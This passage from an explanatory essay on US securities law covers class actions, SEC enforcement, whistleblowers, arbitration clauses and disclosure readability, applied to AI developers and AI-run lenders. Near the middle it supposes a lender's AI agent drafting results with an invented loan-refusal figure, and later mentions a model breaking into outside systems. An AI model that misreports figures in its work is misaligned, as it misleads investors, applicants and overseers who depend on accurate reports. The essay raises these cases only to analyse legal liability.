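| Reliance on the statement | Usually no need to prove it | Investor must prove it, often with the help of a presumption |
| Cause of the loss | Defendant must show that something else caused it | Investor must show that the falsehood caused it |
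| Silence about a required fact | Covered | Not covered unless it makes another statement misleading |

Reliance used to be the main obstacle to suing as a group. If a false profit figure costs each of 100,000 investors $500, nobody would pay a lawyer to pursue one claim, but together the claims are worth $50 million, and a lawyer might take them for a share of the proceeds. Judges allow such a class action for damages only if the investors' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. Reliance is an individual question because it depends on whether each investor read the figure and believed it.

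In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the case about merger talks, the Supreme Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said in public, and that investors rely on the price. Courts therefore presume that investors relied on the company's public statements, so someone who never read the annual report can still sue. Lawyers call this the fraud-on-the-market presumption.

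### How Congress and the courts narrowed the suits

By the 1990s companies were complaining that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell, often on behalf of clients they had lined up in advance. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 over President Clinton's veto. The act directs judges to let the investor with the largest loss, usually an institution, lead the case. It also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering.

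Two other parts of the 1995 Act matter more for legibility. The complaint must set out facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, and investors generally cannot demand the company's internal documents until the judge has let the case proceed. Because investors must show what the executives knew without seeing these documents, their lawyers often depend on interviews with former employees. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference of fraud must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

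Companies have repeatedly asked the Court to abandon the *Basic* presumption. The Court refused in *Halliburton II* (2014), but it let companies block a class action early by showing that the statement had not affected the share price. Goldman Sachs did so in 2023, when an appeals court found that the bank's general assurances about how it handled conflicts of interest were too vague to have kept the price up. A developer's general promise to build AI safely could be just as hard to sue over.

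Investors can also rarely sue those who help a company deceive them. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled out private suits for aiding a fraud. In *Stoneridge* (2008), a cable company had overpaid two suppliers by $20 for each set-top box. The suppliers returned the money by buying advertising, which the cable company reported as revenue. The Court dismissed the investors' claims against the suppliers because the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers did. Investors can still sue an auditor over its own false opinion, but not for helping with a statement that only the company made.

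In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure silence. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil, and a new international limit on sulphur threatened demand for the oil. The company did not discuss the limit in its reports, although investors argued that SEC rules required it to. Its shares fell by about 41 per cent when it announced that customers were giving up storage. Under this ruling, investors have less scope to sue a listed developer that says nothing about a dangerous incident than one that describes it misleadingly, although the SEC can still act against the silent developer.

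### From price inflation to a settlement

Suppose an insurer with 100 million shares says its AI agents settle 90 per cent of claims without human help, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Its shares trade at $50 instead of $40 until the truth comes out.

| Investor | Bought | Sold | Damages per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Before the false statement, at $40 | Still holds | $0 |
| B | While the price was inflated, at $50 | Still holds | $10 |
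| C | While the price was inflated, at $50 | Before the truth came out, at $50 | $0 |

If 30 million shares are in B's position, the damages are $300 million. Large cases usually settle for well under a tenth of the estimated damages. If this case settles for 7 per cent, the insurer and its own insurers pay $21 million, or 70 cents per damaged share. If the lawyers take a quarter of that, B receives about 53 cents for each $10 lost.

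The inflation is much harder to measure in a real case, because other news moves the price on the same days and the inflation itself may change over time. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court reversed the decision to let Boeing's shareholders sue as a class, because their expert had listed possible methods without saying how he would calculate the inflation on any given day.

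### Filings and settlements in 2025 and 2026

Cornerstone counted 207 securities class actions in 2025 and 121 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, about one in 23 companies on the main American exchanges would face a suit in 2026. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026), which covers only federal courts, counts 118 in the same six months. It reports that 105 cases ended in that time, 65 by dismissal and 40 by settlement. A few large cases pulled the average settlement up to $54 million, while the median was $18 million.

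Suits about AI are becoming more common. Cornerstone found 15 in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. They made up 13 per cent of the main filings but 73 per cent of the market value that companies lost when the disputed news came out. Three very large cases account for nearly all of that 73 per cent. The loss includes falls in share price for any reason, so it is a poor measure of how much fraud there was.

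Investor lawsuits rarely go to trial. Three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, the first verdicts since 2024. One jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter, and the other two cleared the defendants.

### Who pays, and whether the suits deter anyone

Critics object that shareholders fund their own compensation. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 million of the insurer's shares and bought 300,000 of them at the inflated price. It receives about $157,500 from the settlement. But paying the $21 million lowers the value of each share by 21 cents, so the fund also loses $210,000. It ends up $52,500 worse off, which is its part of the lawyers' fee. In practice, liability insurance often covers much of the bill, but companies pay the premiums with their shareholders' money.

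The managers who made the false statement seldom pay anything. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found that outside directors had paid with their own money in only 13 cases in 25 years. Scott and Silverman (2013), in *Stockholder Adoption of Mandatory Individual Arbitration for Stockholder Disputes*, argue that class actions are expensive and offer only uncertain compensation and deterrence.

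Defenders reply that compensation does not matter if the suits discourage lying. An executive may fear months of testimony, the release of old emails and the loss of a job even if an insurer pays the settlement. Gains and losses from settlements also do not cancel out for investors who own only a few companies. Private lawyers can bring cases when the SEC lacks the money or the will.

Studies of disclosure only partly support the defenders of these lawsuits. Joel Houston and colleagues found in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019) that companies published fewer profit forecasts when court rulings made class actions less likely, and more when rulings made them more likely. But Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in 2018 that companies disclosed more when states made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Jonathan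 Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk reported in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after investors had sued them. The threat of a suit evidently affects how much companies disclose, but these studies mostly measure voluntary disclosures, so they don't show whether the threat makes required disclosures more truthful.

### Mandatory arbitration

A company could avoid class actions with a clause requiring each shareholder to take any complaint to a private arbitrator alone. A shareholder who lost $1,000 could not cover the fee of even one expert on share prices with the money at stake. For decades the SEC discouraged these clauses by declining to speed up the registration of companies that had them. The investment firm Carlyle dropped its clause in 2012 after the SEC objected.

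The SEC's September 2025 policy statement, *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers*, ended this practice. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *CCMR Statement Re. Mandatory Individual Arbitration* (2025) supports the change, arguing that federal arbitration law protects companies' and shareholders' right to choose arbitration.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which had amended its own law weeks earlier. Under the amendment, a company that limits where shareholders can bring such claims must leave at least one Delaware court open to them. HSF Kramer (2025) said this effectively rules out mandatory arbitration. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disputes that reading, and a rebuttal on the same forum answers that the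 state's corporate lawyers had agreed on it. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock think Delaware may have to allow mandatory arbitration or lose companies to other states. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026), recommends allowing arbitration clauses only in a company's charter, so that directors could not impose one on their own by changing the bylaws.

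Few companies have adopted mandatory arbitration clauses since the SEC changed its policy on them. Zion Oil & Gas became the first in December 2025, according to Goodwin's *Reactions to the SEC's Change in Policy to Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). It had moved from Delaware to Texas and did not hold a shareholder vote on the clause. SpaceX, also a Texas company, followed when it listed in June 2026. In the year after the policy change, more than 330 other companies went public without such a clause, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*. Some may have feared that investors would object, since Glass Lewis, which advises large shareholders on how to vote, generally opposes the clauses.

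Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, explains SpaceX's method in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026):

1. The bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court.
2. Federal law lets only federal courts hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, which include those under Rule 10b-5, so the state court must turn them away.
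3. The bylaws send whatever the state court cannot hear to arbitration.
4. Shareholders may not sue as a class in either place.

Arbitrators must still apply the strict requirements of the 1995 Act and explain their decisions. Manesh concludes that SpaceX has copied almost everything about federal litigation except the class action. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a court challenge and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Until a court rules, the clause covers what SpaceX tells investors about xAI. On the usual reading of Delaware law, Anthropic could not adopt a similar clause.

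### Suits over statements about AI

In April 2026 investors sued Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending platform. According to *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* (Jackson, Russo and Flamenbaum, 2026), the complaint alleges that Upstart exaggerated the accuracy of its lending model, Model 22, while the model was overreacting to economic signals, approving too few loans and reducing revenue. No court has ruled on these allegations.

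Investors sued General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full story came out only after California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a judge compared Cruise's statements with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed, finding that the investors had adequately alleged both falsehood and scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness).

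Lawyers at the firm Cooley expect more such comparisons as states make developers file safety reports. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives the example of a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to send their directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a company had played down a risk that appeared in those summaries, investors could use them as evidence that it knew about the risk.

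Cruise had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a category in an engineering standard. The judge let investors sue only over "Level 4", because the standard gave it a definite meaning. Pao and colleagues therefore suggest that plain, nontechnical language is safer for companies to use in public statements. A company that follows this advice may become harder both to sue and to understand. An AI law could prevent that by requiring companies to report defined figures, such as the share of loan decisions that reviewers reversed.

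Long lists of warnings, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, offer protection too. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 an appeals court let investors sue Facebook because it had warned that others might misuse its users' data after the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A developer that warned its models "could" break into outside systems, after one of them had, would risk a similar lawsuit.

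### When no person knew

Scienter is hardest to prove when an AI system wrote the statement. Suppose a lender's agent drafts the quarterly results and reports that the lender refused 20 per cent of applicants, when it refused 30 per cent. The finance chief approves the draft without checking it. The agent has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so investors must show that a person knew the figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They might succeed if the finance chief had seen the agent invent figures before. If nobody was paying attention, the lender can argue that it was only careless, which is not enough for liability under Rule 10b-5.

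Investors would also struggle to gather evidence. A lender run largely by agents has few former employees for the investors' lawyers to interview. The agents' logs might show exactly where the figure came from, but under the 1995 Act investors normally cannot demand the logs until they have persuaded a judge that somebody probably meant to deceive.

Section 11 avoids this problem because the issuer's liability does not depend on its state of mind. A law on AI-driven operations could do the same by making an organisation liable for any materially false figure it publishes about its systems, whoever or whatever produced it. Managers could have a diligence defence if they had tested the figure, for instance by having someone recount a sample of refusals. This would give them a reason to check, whereas under a rule that requires scienter they can be better off not knowing.

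### People who own no shares

Even a strict rule of this kind would not help most people affected by AI if only investors could use it. In *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975), the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to people who had bought or sold the securities. In the Upstart case, for example, investors complain that Model 22 refused too many loans and so reduced revenue. An applicant whom the model wrongly refused cannot join the suit, because that person did not lose money on shares. If the model had instead made money by treating applicants unfairly, the share price might have risen and investors would have had nothing to sue over.

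People without shares have to sue under another area of law. The civil rights organisation NAACP, for example, is suing SpaceX over pollution linked to xAI's data centres. RTTNews' *DOJ Backs SpaceX In NAACP Pollution Lawsuit Over XAI Data Centers* reports that the Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case. Someone refused a loan would often struggle to put a figure on the harm.

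Congress has dealt with that difficulty before by fixing the amount of damages. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that wilfully breaks the rules on credit reports owes each affected consumer between $100 and $1,000 without proof of a financial loss. The Supreme Court still requires some real harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them recover damages for this error because the bureau had sent their reports to lenders or other businesses, but not the 6,332 whose reports had stayed in its files. An applicant whom an AI agent had wrongly refused could probably meet this test, but someone who had merely read the lender's false refusal rate probably could not.

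## Enforcement by public authorities

Unlike private investors, the SEC can pursue a company for a false statement even if nobody has lost money on it. It also has milder tools, and most companies never receive anything harsher than a letter.

### From a letter to a prison sentence

The SEC's main tools, from mild to severe, are:

- Comment letters. The staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If something looks wrong or unclear, they write to the company, which usually has ten business days to answer. They later publish the correspondence, so investors can read it too.
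- Stop orders. The SEC can suspend a false or incomplete registration statement, which halts the sale of the securities.
- Restatement. A company that finds a material error in its accounts must correct them, and it has four business days to warn investors not to rely on the old ones. The staff's questions sometimes lead to this. Since December 2023, listed companies must also take back bonuses that executives received because of the wrong figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong.
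- Payments. Wrongdoers may have to hand over their profits, which lawyers call disgorgement, and pay a penalty on top. Penalties come in three tiers, the highest for fraud that causes or risks large losses. The maximum was $725,000 per violation in 2024, or the wrongdoer's gain if that is larger. Lawyers can argue at length over whether one false report sent to 1,000 investors is one violation or 1,000.
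- Bars. A court can ban people from serving as officers or directors of public companies. The SEC obtained 119 such bans in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).
- Referral for prosecution. The SEC cannot send anyone to prison, but it can pass its evidence to the Justice Department. A chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years.

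Before bringing a case, SEC staff normally tell the target what charges they plan to recommend and let it respond. Many investigations end without a case. In the 2025 fiscal year the SEC closed 1,095 matters that way and filed 456 enforcement actions.

### What *SEC v. Jarkesy* took away

Until 2024 the SEC could try a fraud case before a judge on its own staff and impose the fine itself. These hearings had no jury and allowed evidence that a federal court would exclude. Before 2010 the SEC could impose fines this way only on firms registered with it, such as brokers, but the Dodd-Frank Act extended the power to everyone.

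George Jarkesy raised about $24 million from 120 investors for two funds. The SEC accused him of lying about the funds' strategy, auditor and value, and in 2020 it fined him and his firm $300,000 after an in-house hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to a jury. It reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims that juries have heard for centuries, and that the purpose of a fine is to punish. The SEC must therefore go to federal court to fine someone for fraud, unless the defendant settles.

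Proskauer's *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties* notes that the *Jarkesy* ruling may not cover in-house cases in which the SEC seeks only disgorgement or an order to stop. The SEC has also continued to settle cases in-house. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that 12 of the 16 cases the SEC brought against public companies and their subsidiaries in the 2026 fiscal year were in-house proceedings that began and ended on the same day. The ruling matters most when a defendant contests the case, because the SEC must then pay for a trial. A federal agency that fined AI developers for false safety reports would probably face the same limit. *Jarkesy* left open whether the agency could fine developers in-house for filing late or not at all, violations that look less like fraud.

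### Who uncovers frauds

The SEC can punish only the frauds that somebody notices. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from investors' class actions and removed the weak ones, then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board:

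| Who uncovered the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Investors' lawyers | 3% |

The press exposed almost a quarter of the frauds when they are weighted by size. The study credits a Wall Street Journal report with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or soon after, compared with a normal turnover of about 5 per cent.

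These shares cover only frauds that came to light, so they are little help in estimating how many frauds the SEC or the auditors prevented. A journalist's story may also have begun with an employee's secret tip.

Employees know the most but are often punished for reporting fraud. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. A federal law on fraud against the government gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in others.

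The Dodd-Frank Act created a similar reward for reporting securities violations. Anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by using a lawyer. The SEC awarded $255 million in the 2024 fiscal year, $60 million in 2025 and more than $158 million, shared by 65 people, in 2026. A few large awards can greatly change the yearly total, so it is a poor measure of how well the programme works.

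A lender run largely by AI agents would have few employees, the group that uncovered the most frauds in the study. Industry regulators, who often came across frauds while looking for something else, would have to find more of them.

### Private lawsuits or public officials

Economists disagree about whether public enforcement helps at all. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, compared the securities laws of 49 countries with the development of their stock markets. They found strong evidence that markets benefit from disclosure rules and from rules that make it easier for investors to sue, but little evidence that they benefit from public enforcement. The World Bank adopted this conclusion in its advice to governments.

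La Porta and his colleagues had scored each regulator on its formal powers, such as whether it was independent and could demand documents or seek criminal penalties. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that many regulators never use their powers. They measured each regulator's staff per million people and its budget relative to the size of the economy. Canada had nearly 39 regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had about eight. France scored well above average for formal powers, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the average.

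These measures gave the opposite result. Countries that spent more on enforcement had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new listings. Disclosure rules still mattered, but rules that made it easier to sue mostly did not. A 2024 review, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, reports that later studies have also contradicted La Porta and his colleagues' finding on public enforcement.

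The two papers disagree largely because one measured regulators' formal powers and the other measured their resources. Resources seem the better measure. Jackson and Roe found no positive correlation between two well-known scores of formal powers, including the one La Porta and his colleagues used, so it is unlikely that both scores measure strong enforcement. But a budget is an imperfect measure too, since a regulator can waste it. Causation may also run from market size to enforcement, because a country with a large stock market has more voters who want protection and more money to pay for it. Jackson and Roe think causation runs in both directions.

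Both papers found that disclosure rules were associated with stronger markets, though neither measured whether companies' reports were true. Jackson and Roe's evidence gives lawmakers a reason to doubt an AI law that grants an agency wide powers but no staff.

### Reputation and fines

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The companies lost more than 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputations, as customers bought less and lenders and suppliers asked for tougher terms.

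According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff works, a company whose false accounts inflate its market value by $100 million loses that $100 million when the truth comes out, plus about $36 million in expected legal penalties and $271 million in reputation. The reputation figure is an estimate of what remains after the other losses, so it may include the effect of unrelated bad news. The companies behind these figures lost their reputations partly because the SEC had exposed them, so reputation cannot simply replace enforcement.

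Reputational loss also protects some victims better than others. A company that lies to investors or customers needs to regain their trust, but a polluting factory's neighbours may never buy anything from it. An earlier study by Karpoff and other colleagues, summarised by the investment firm Mirova, found no statistically detectable loss of reputation from environmental violations. Someone whom an AI agent wrongly refuses a loan is in a similar position if the lender's other customers and its investors do not care. For harm of this kind, deterrence has to come mostly from the fine.

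### Fewer cases since 2024

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the last three:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Penalties and disgorgement ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

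The record sum for 2025 is misleading. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of it to a judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, a case the SEC had begun years earlier. Excluding that judgment and amounts defendants had already paid in other cases, the total was $2.7 billion. The comparable figure for 2026 is $860 million, about two-thirds lower.

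Cases against public companies and their subsidiaries fell even faster, from 56 to 16, the fewest since the count began in 2010. Randall reports that for the first time none involved the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, passed after the bribery scandals of the 1970s. In February 2025, President Trump had told the Justice Department to pause its own enforcement of the Act.

The SEC's leaders say their predecessors chased headlines and high case counts. They cite 95 cases since 2022 over firms' failure to keep business messages, which they say identified no direct harm to investors. They now want to concentrate on fraud, and say fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results. Hodgkins replies in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC has for decades also enforced the rules meant to prevent fraud. The agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two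 years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

The change in priorities and the loss of staff probably both contributed, but the totals do not show how much each mattered. If the SEC's account is right, the fraud cases it began in 2025 should start to appear in the 2027 figures. If they do not, the loss of staff will look like the better explanation. The SEC hopes that a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the federal government's new term for AI, will help it spot suspicious figures sooner.

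### False claims about AI

The SEC has used old fraud laws against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that its AI used data about their spending and social media to choose investments, but it had never used the data that way.

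Presto Automation, then a listed company, sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It said the software removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 without a fine.

Three months later the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. According to the charges, he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand. Federal prosecutors also brought a criminal case. Nate was a private company with no duty to publish accounts, but the law against fraud covers any sale of shares.

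None of these cases required a new rule about AI, because existing rules against false statements already cover statements about software. The SEC also has an advantage over private investors because, under the part of the Securities Act of 1933 it used against Presto, it needs to prove only carelessness when a company has raised money with a false statement. A lender that sold bonds using a refusal rate invented by an AI agent could therefore face a penalty even if no person knew the rate was false.

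But if Presto had said nothing about how its software worked, no rule would have required it to publish the share of orders that people handled.

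## Keeping disclosure readable

If a rule had required Presto to publish that share, the company could have complied by putting it on page 140 of its annual report, where few investors would have noticed it.

Some filings are too long for anyone to finish. Some consist largely of boilerplate, standard wording repeated across reports that reveals little about the particular organisation. Others contain an important fact hidden among trivial ones. In its 1999 annual report, for example, Enron disclosed in a footnote that a senior officer ran a partnership that did business with the company, but it did not say that the officer was Fastow, its chief financial officer.

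### Why companies write too much

Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk, but rarely for disclosing too many. Harvard Magazine (2019) notes that this gives companies a strong reason to include even the tiniest details. In *Supporting Retail Investors with AI Enhanced Disclosure*, Keltner (2024) attributes the average prospectus's length of 184 pages to fear of lawsuits and to regulators' demands.

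Congress and the SEC also add requirements more often than they remove them. The SEC last overhauled its rule on executive pay in 2006. The Dodd-Frank Act then added several requirements, such as publishing the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) quotes Atkins's complaint that the rule's subsections have nearly reached the end of the alphabet.

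Boilerplate comes mostly from copying. A lawyer who reuses last year's warning, or a competitor's, knows that it has already got past the SEC's staff, while new wording is untested. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) said that companies hesitate to delete old text and that they include passages only because a competitor has them.

Managers can bury bad news in all this text. Courts have occasionally treated a buried fact as undisclosed, but they usually ask whether a company published the fact, not how easily a reader could find it.

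### What fills an annual report

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined 75,991 annual reports by 10,452 American companies. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. At 250 words a minute, the median 2013 report takes more than three hours to read, and Anthropic's prospectus would take 16 hours.

The study used software that sorts text into topics by which words tend to appear together. It attributes virtually all of the growth to three of its 150 topics: fair value and write-downs, internal controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Reports from companies outside the United States, which the SEC's rules on controls and risk factors did not cover, contained almost nothing on those two topics. Litigation risk and business complexity explained little of the growth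 over time, though fear of lawsuits may still explain why companies answer a new rule at such length.

"Virtually all" may be too strong, because the three topics together grew by almost 10,000 words while the median report grew by about 27,000. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the way the study counted words. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one of the study's findings.

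The quality of the text differs by topic:

| Topic | Words in boilerplate sentences | Words in sentences that reuse last year's phrases | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 4.3 |
| Fair value and write-downs | 36% | 84% | 6.2 |
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 1.3 |
| Topics unrelated to compliance | 23% | 65% | 18.9 |

Statements on internal controls are boilerplate because the law largely prescribes what managers must say. The median company wrote 3,900 words on the subject in 2006, and about 2,100 after regulators let auditors combine two reports into one.

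Risk factors are harder to judge. They contain no more boilerplate than the median report as a whole, but they rarely include a number and change little from year to year. Companies with little risk also wrote more once the SEC required the section, often in generic terms. But Dyer and colleagues found that companies with more volatile shares wrote more about risk. They also cite a 2016 study by Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues, in which share prices reacted more strongly to risk factors that named particular people, places and amounts, and analysts judged the risks better. So risk factors do carry some information, mainly in details specific to the company.

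### Whether most investors need to read

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compelled disclosure usually fails. Lawmakers may choose the wrong facts, companies may present them badly, and readers may fail to find, understand or use them. Each new requirement may look reasonable alone, but people face far too many disclosures to read them all. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and provokes less opposition than a ban. Most of the book's examples concern ordinary people, such as borrowers signing mortgage papers.

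In *Blinded by the Light* (2003), Troy Paredes, who later became an SEC commissioner, had already made a similar case about investors. He drew on psychological research suggesting that more information improves decisions only up to a point. Beyond that point, people cope by considering fewer factors, and may ignore the ones that matter. Paredes thought this applied to professional analysts too.

The usual reply comes from *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), in which Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman argued that a few expert readers are enough for a share's price to reflect a disclosure. Suppose a share trades at $50, and a footnote reveals a debt that makes the share worth only $45. Fund managers who have read the footnote sell until the price approaches $45. A small investor who buys a week later pays a fair price without reading the report.

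For this to work, the experts must understand the footnote and control enough money to move the price. The short seller James Chanos read Enron's footnote in the autumn of 2000 and could not work out what the partnership's deals meant for the company. He began betting against Enron in November, but the shares still ended the year above $80.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested how well investors read company reports by measuring how much each report differed from the company's previous one. Companies mostly reuse old text, so a large change often means something has gone wrong. The changes predicted lower profits and bankruptcies, yet share prices did not react when the reports came out. The medical company Baxter, for example, expanded its warnings about its infusion pumps in early 2010, but its shares did not fall until that spring, as the pumps' problems became widely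 known. An investor who bought companies that kept their wording and bet against those that changed it could have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than the risks would explain.

The finding supports both sides. The filings contained valuable information, which counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but the expert readers took months to notice it. The 1.88 points are the best of several results, before trading costs, and investors who know about the pattern could eliminate it by trading on it. Sun, a student at the University of California, San Diego, found that a version of the strategy still beat an American share index between January 2020 and June 2026, after adjusting for risk, but this was only one simulation.

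### When there is no share price

Experts who read a company's disclosures can profit by trading on what they learn, and their trades move the share price, which other people can see without reading the disclosures. But if a lender's AI agents wrongly refuse loans without affecting its profit, an analyst earns nothing by finding the error rate on page 140, and the next applicant can't learn of the problem from the share price.

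Insurance is the closest substitute. If wrongly refused applicants could claim compensation, an insurer covering those claims would have to study each lender's error rate and charge careless lenders more. Lenders would then have a reason to improve even if no applicant read the disclosures. But this works only if applicants have a right to compensation and use it.

Loan brokers could also read the reports and send applicants to better lenders, although many brokers earn commission from the lenders they recommend. A regulator could instead act on the published error rate, for instance by rechecking more of a lender's files as the rate rises. That seems the most dependable option because it doesn't require lawsuits or honest brokers.

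### Plain English and tagging

Since 1998 the SEC has required plain English in the cover pages, summaries and risk factors of prospectuses. The requirements Keltner lists include short sentences, everyday words and no legal jargon. Dyer and colleagues measured the readability of annual reports with the Fog index, which estimates the years of education a reader needs from the average sentence length and the percentage of words with more than two syllables. Reports became easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because of the rule, and then harder every year until 2013. Over the whole period, a reader needed about 21 years of education to understand the median report. A company can lower its score by splitting its sentences without making them more informative.

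Tagging is meant to make company accounts easier for computers to read. Companies attach a standard label to each figure in their accounts, using a system called XBRL that the SEC began to phase in in 2009. A program can then collect revenue figures from thousands of companies without anyone copying them from a page. Dyer and colleagues cite evidence that companies published more figures after tagging began, presumably because investors could use them with less effort. However, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White found in a 2014 study that trading costs initially rose around the first tagged reports, a sign that investors with better software had gained an advantage over others.

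Tags make figures easy to find but not always comparable across companies, because a company may create its own tag when no standard one fits.

### The SEC's attempt to cut

In January 2026 the SEC began a review of all of Regulation S-K, its main list of what filings must contain besides the financial statements. Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026) records that the SEC took suggestions until 13 April. Several law firms asked for a "materiality overlay", which would let a company skip any item it considered immaterial. Chairman Atkins said in July that this might help, but only if companies did leave out immaterial items.

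Some evidence supports the idea. Dyer and colleagues found that companies tailored their text on fair value, where they could omit what was immaterial, better than their text on controls or risks. But when an item is missing, a reader can't tell whether the company had nothing to report or its managers decided the matter was unimportant. Atkins also insists that information is material only if it helps investors judge financial returns, so a company could skip questions about harm to anyone else.

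The most detailed proposal so far concerns executive pay. It grew out of a 2025 round table, and the SEC (2026) published it on 13 November. Companies would usually report on two executives instead of five or more, and three tables would replace the main four. They would disclose an executive's perks, such as private flights, only if the total was at least $150,000, instead of the current $10,000. The simpler tables would mainly remove clutter, but readers would lose facts about the executives no longer covered and about perks below the new threshold. If the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, most companies will first have to follow it in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster.

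Another proposal might make reports harder to read. Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, reports that in September the SEC proposed dropping the "glossy report", the annual report that companies send to shareholders. The SEC argues that it duplicates Form 10-K. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that the glossy report is usually easier to read and may contain additional information. Dropping it would save companies money but leave small investors with only the 10-K.

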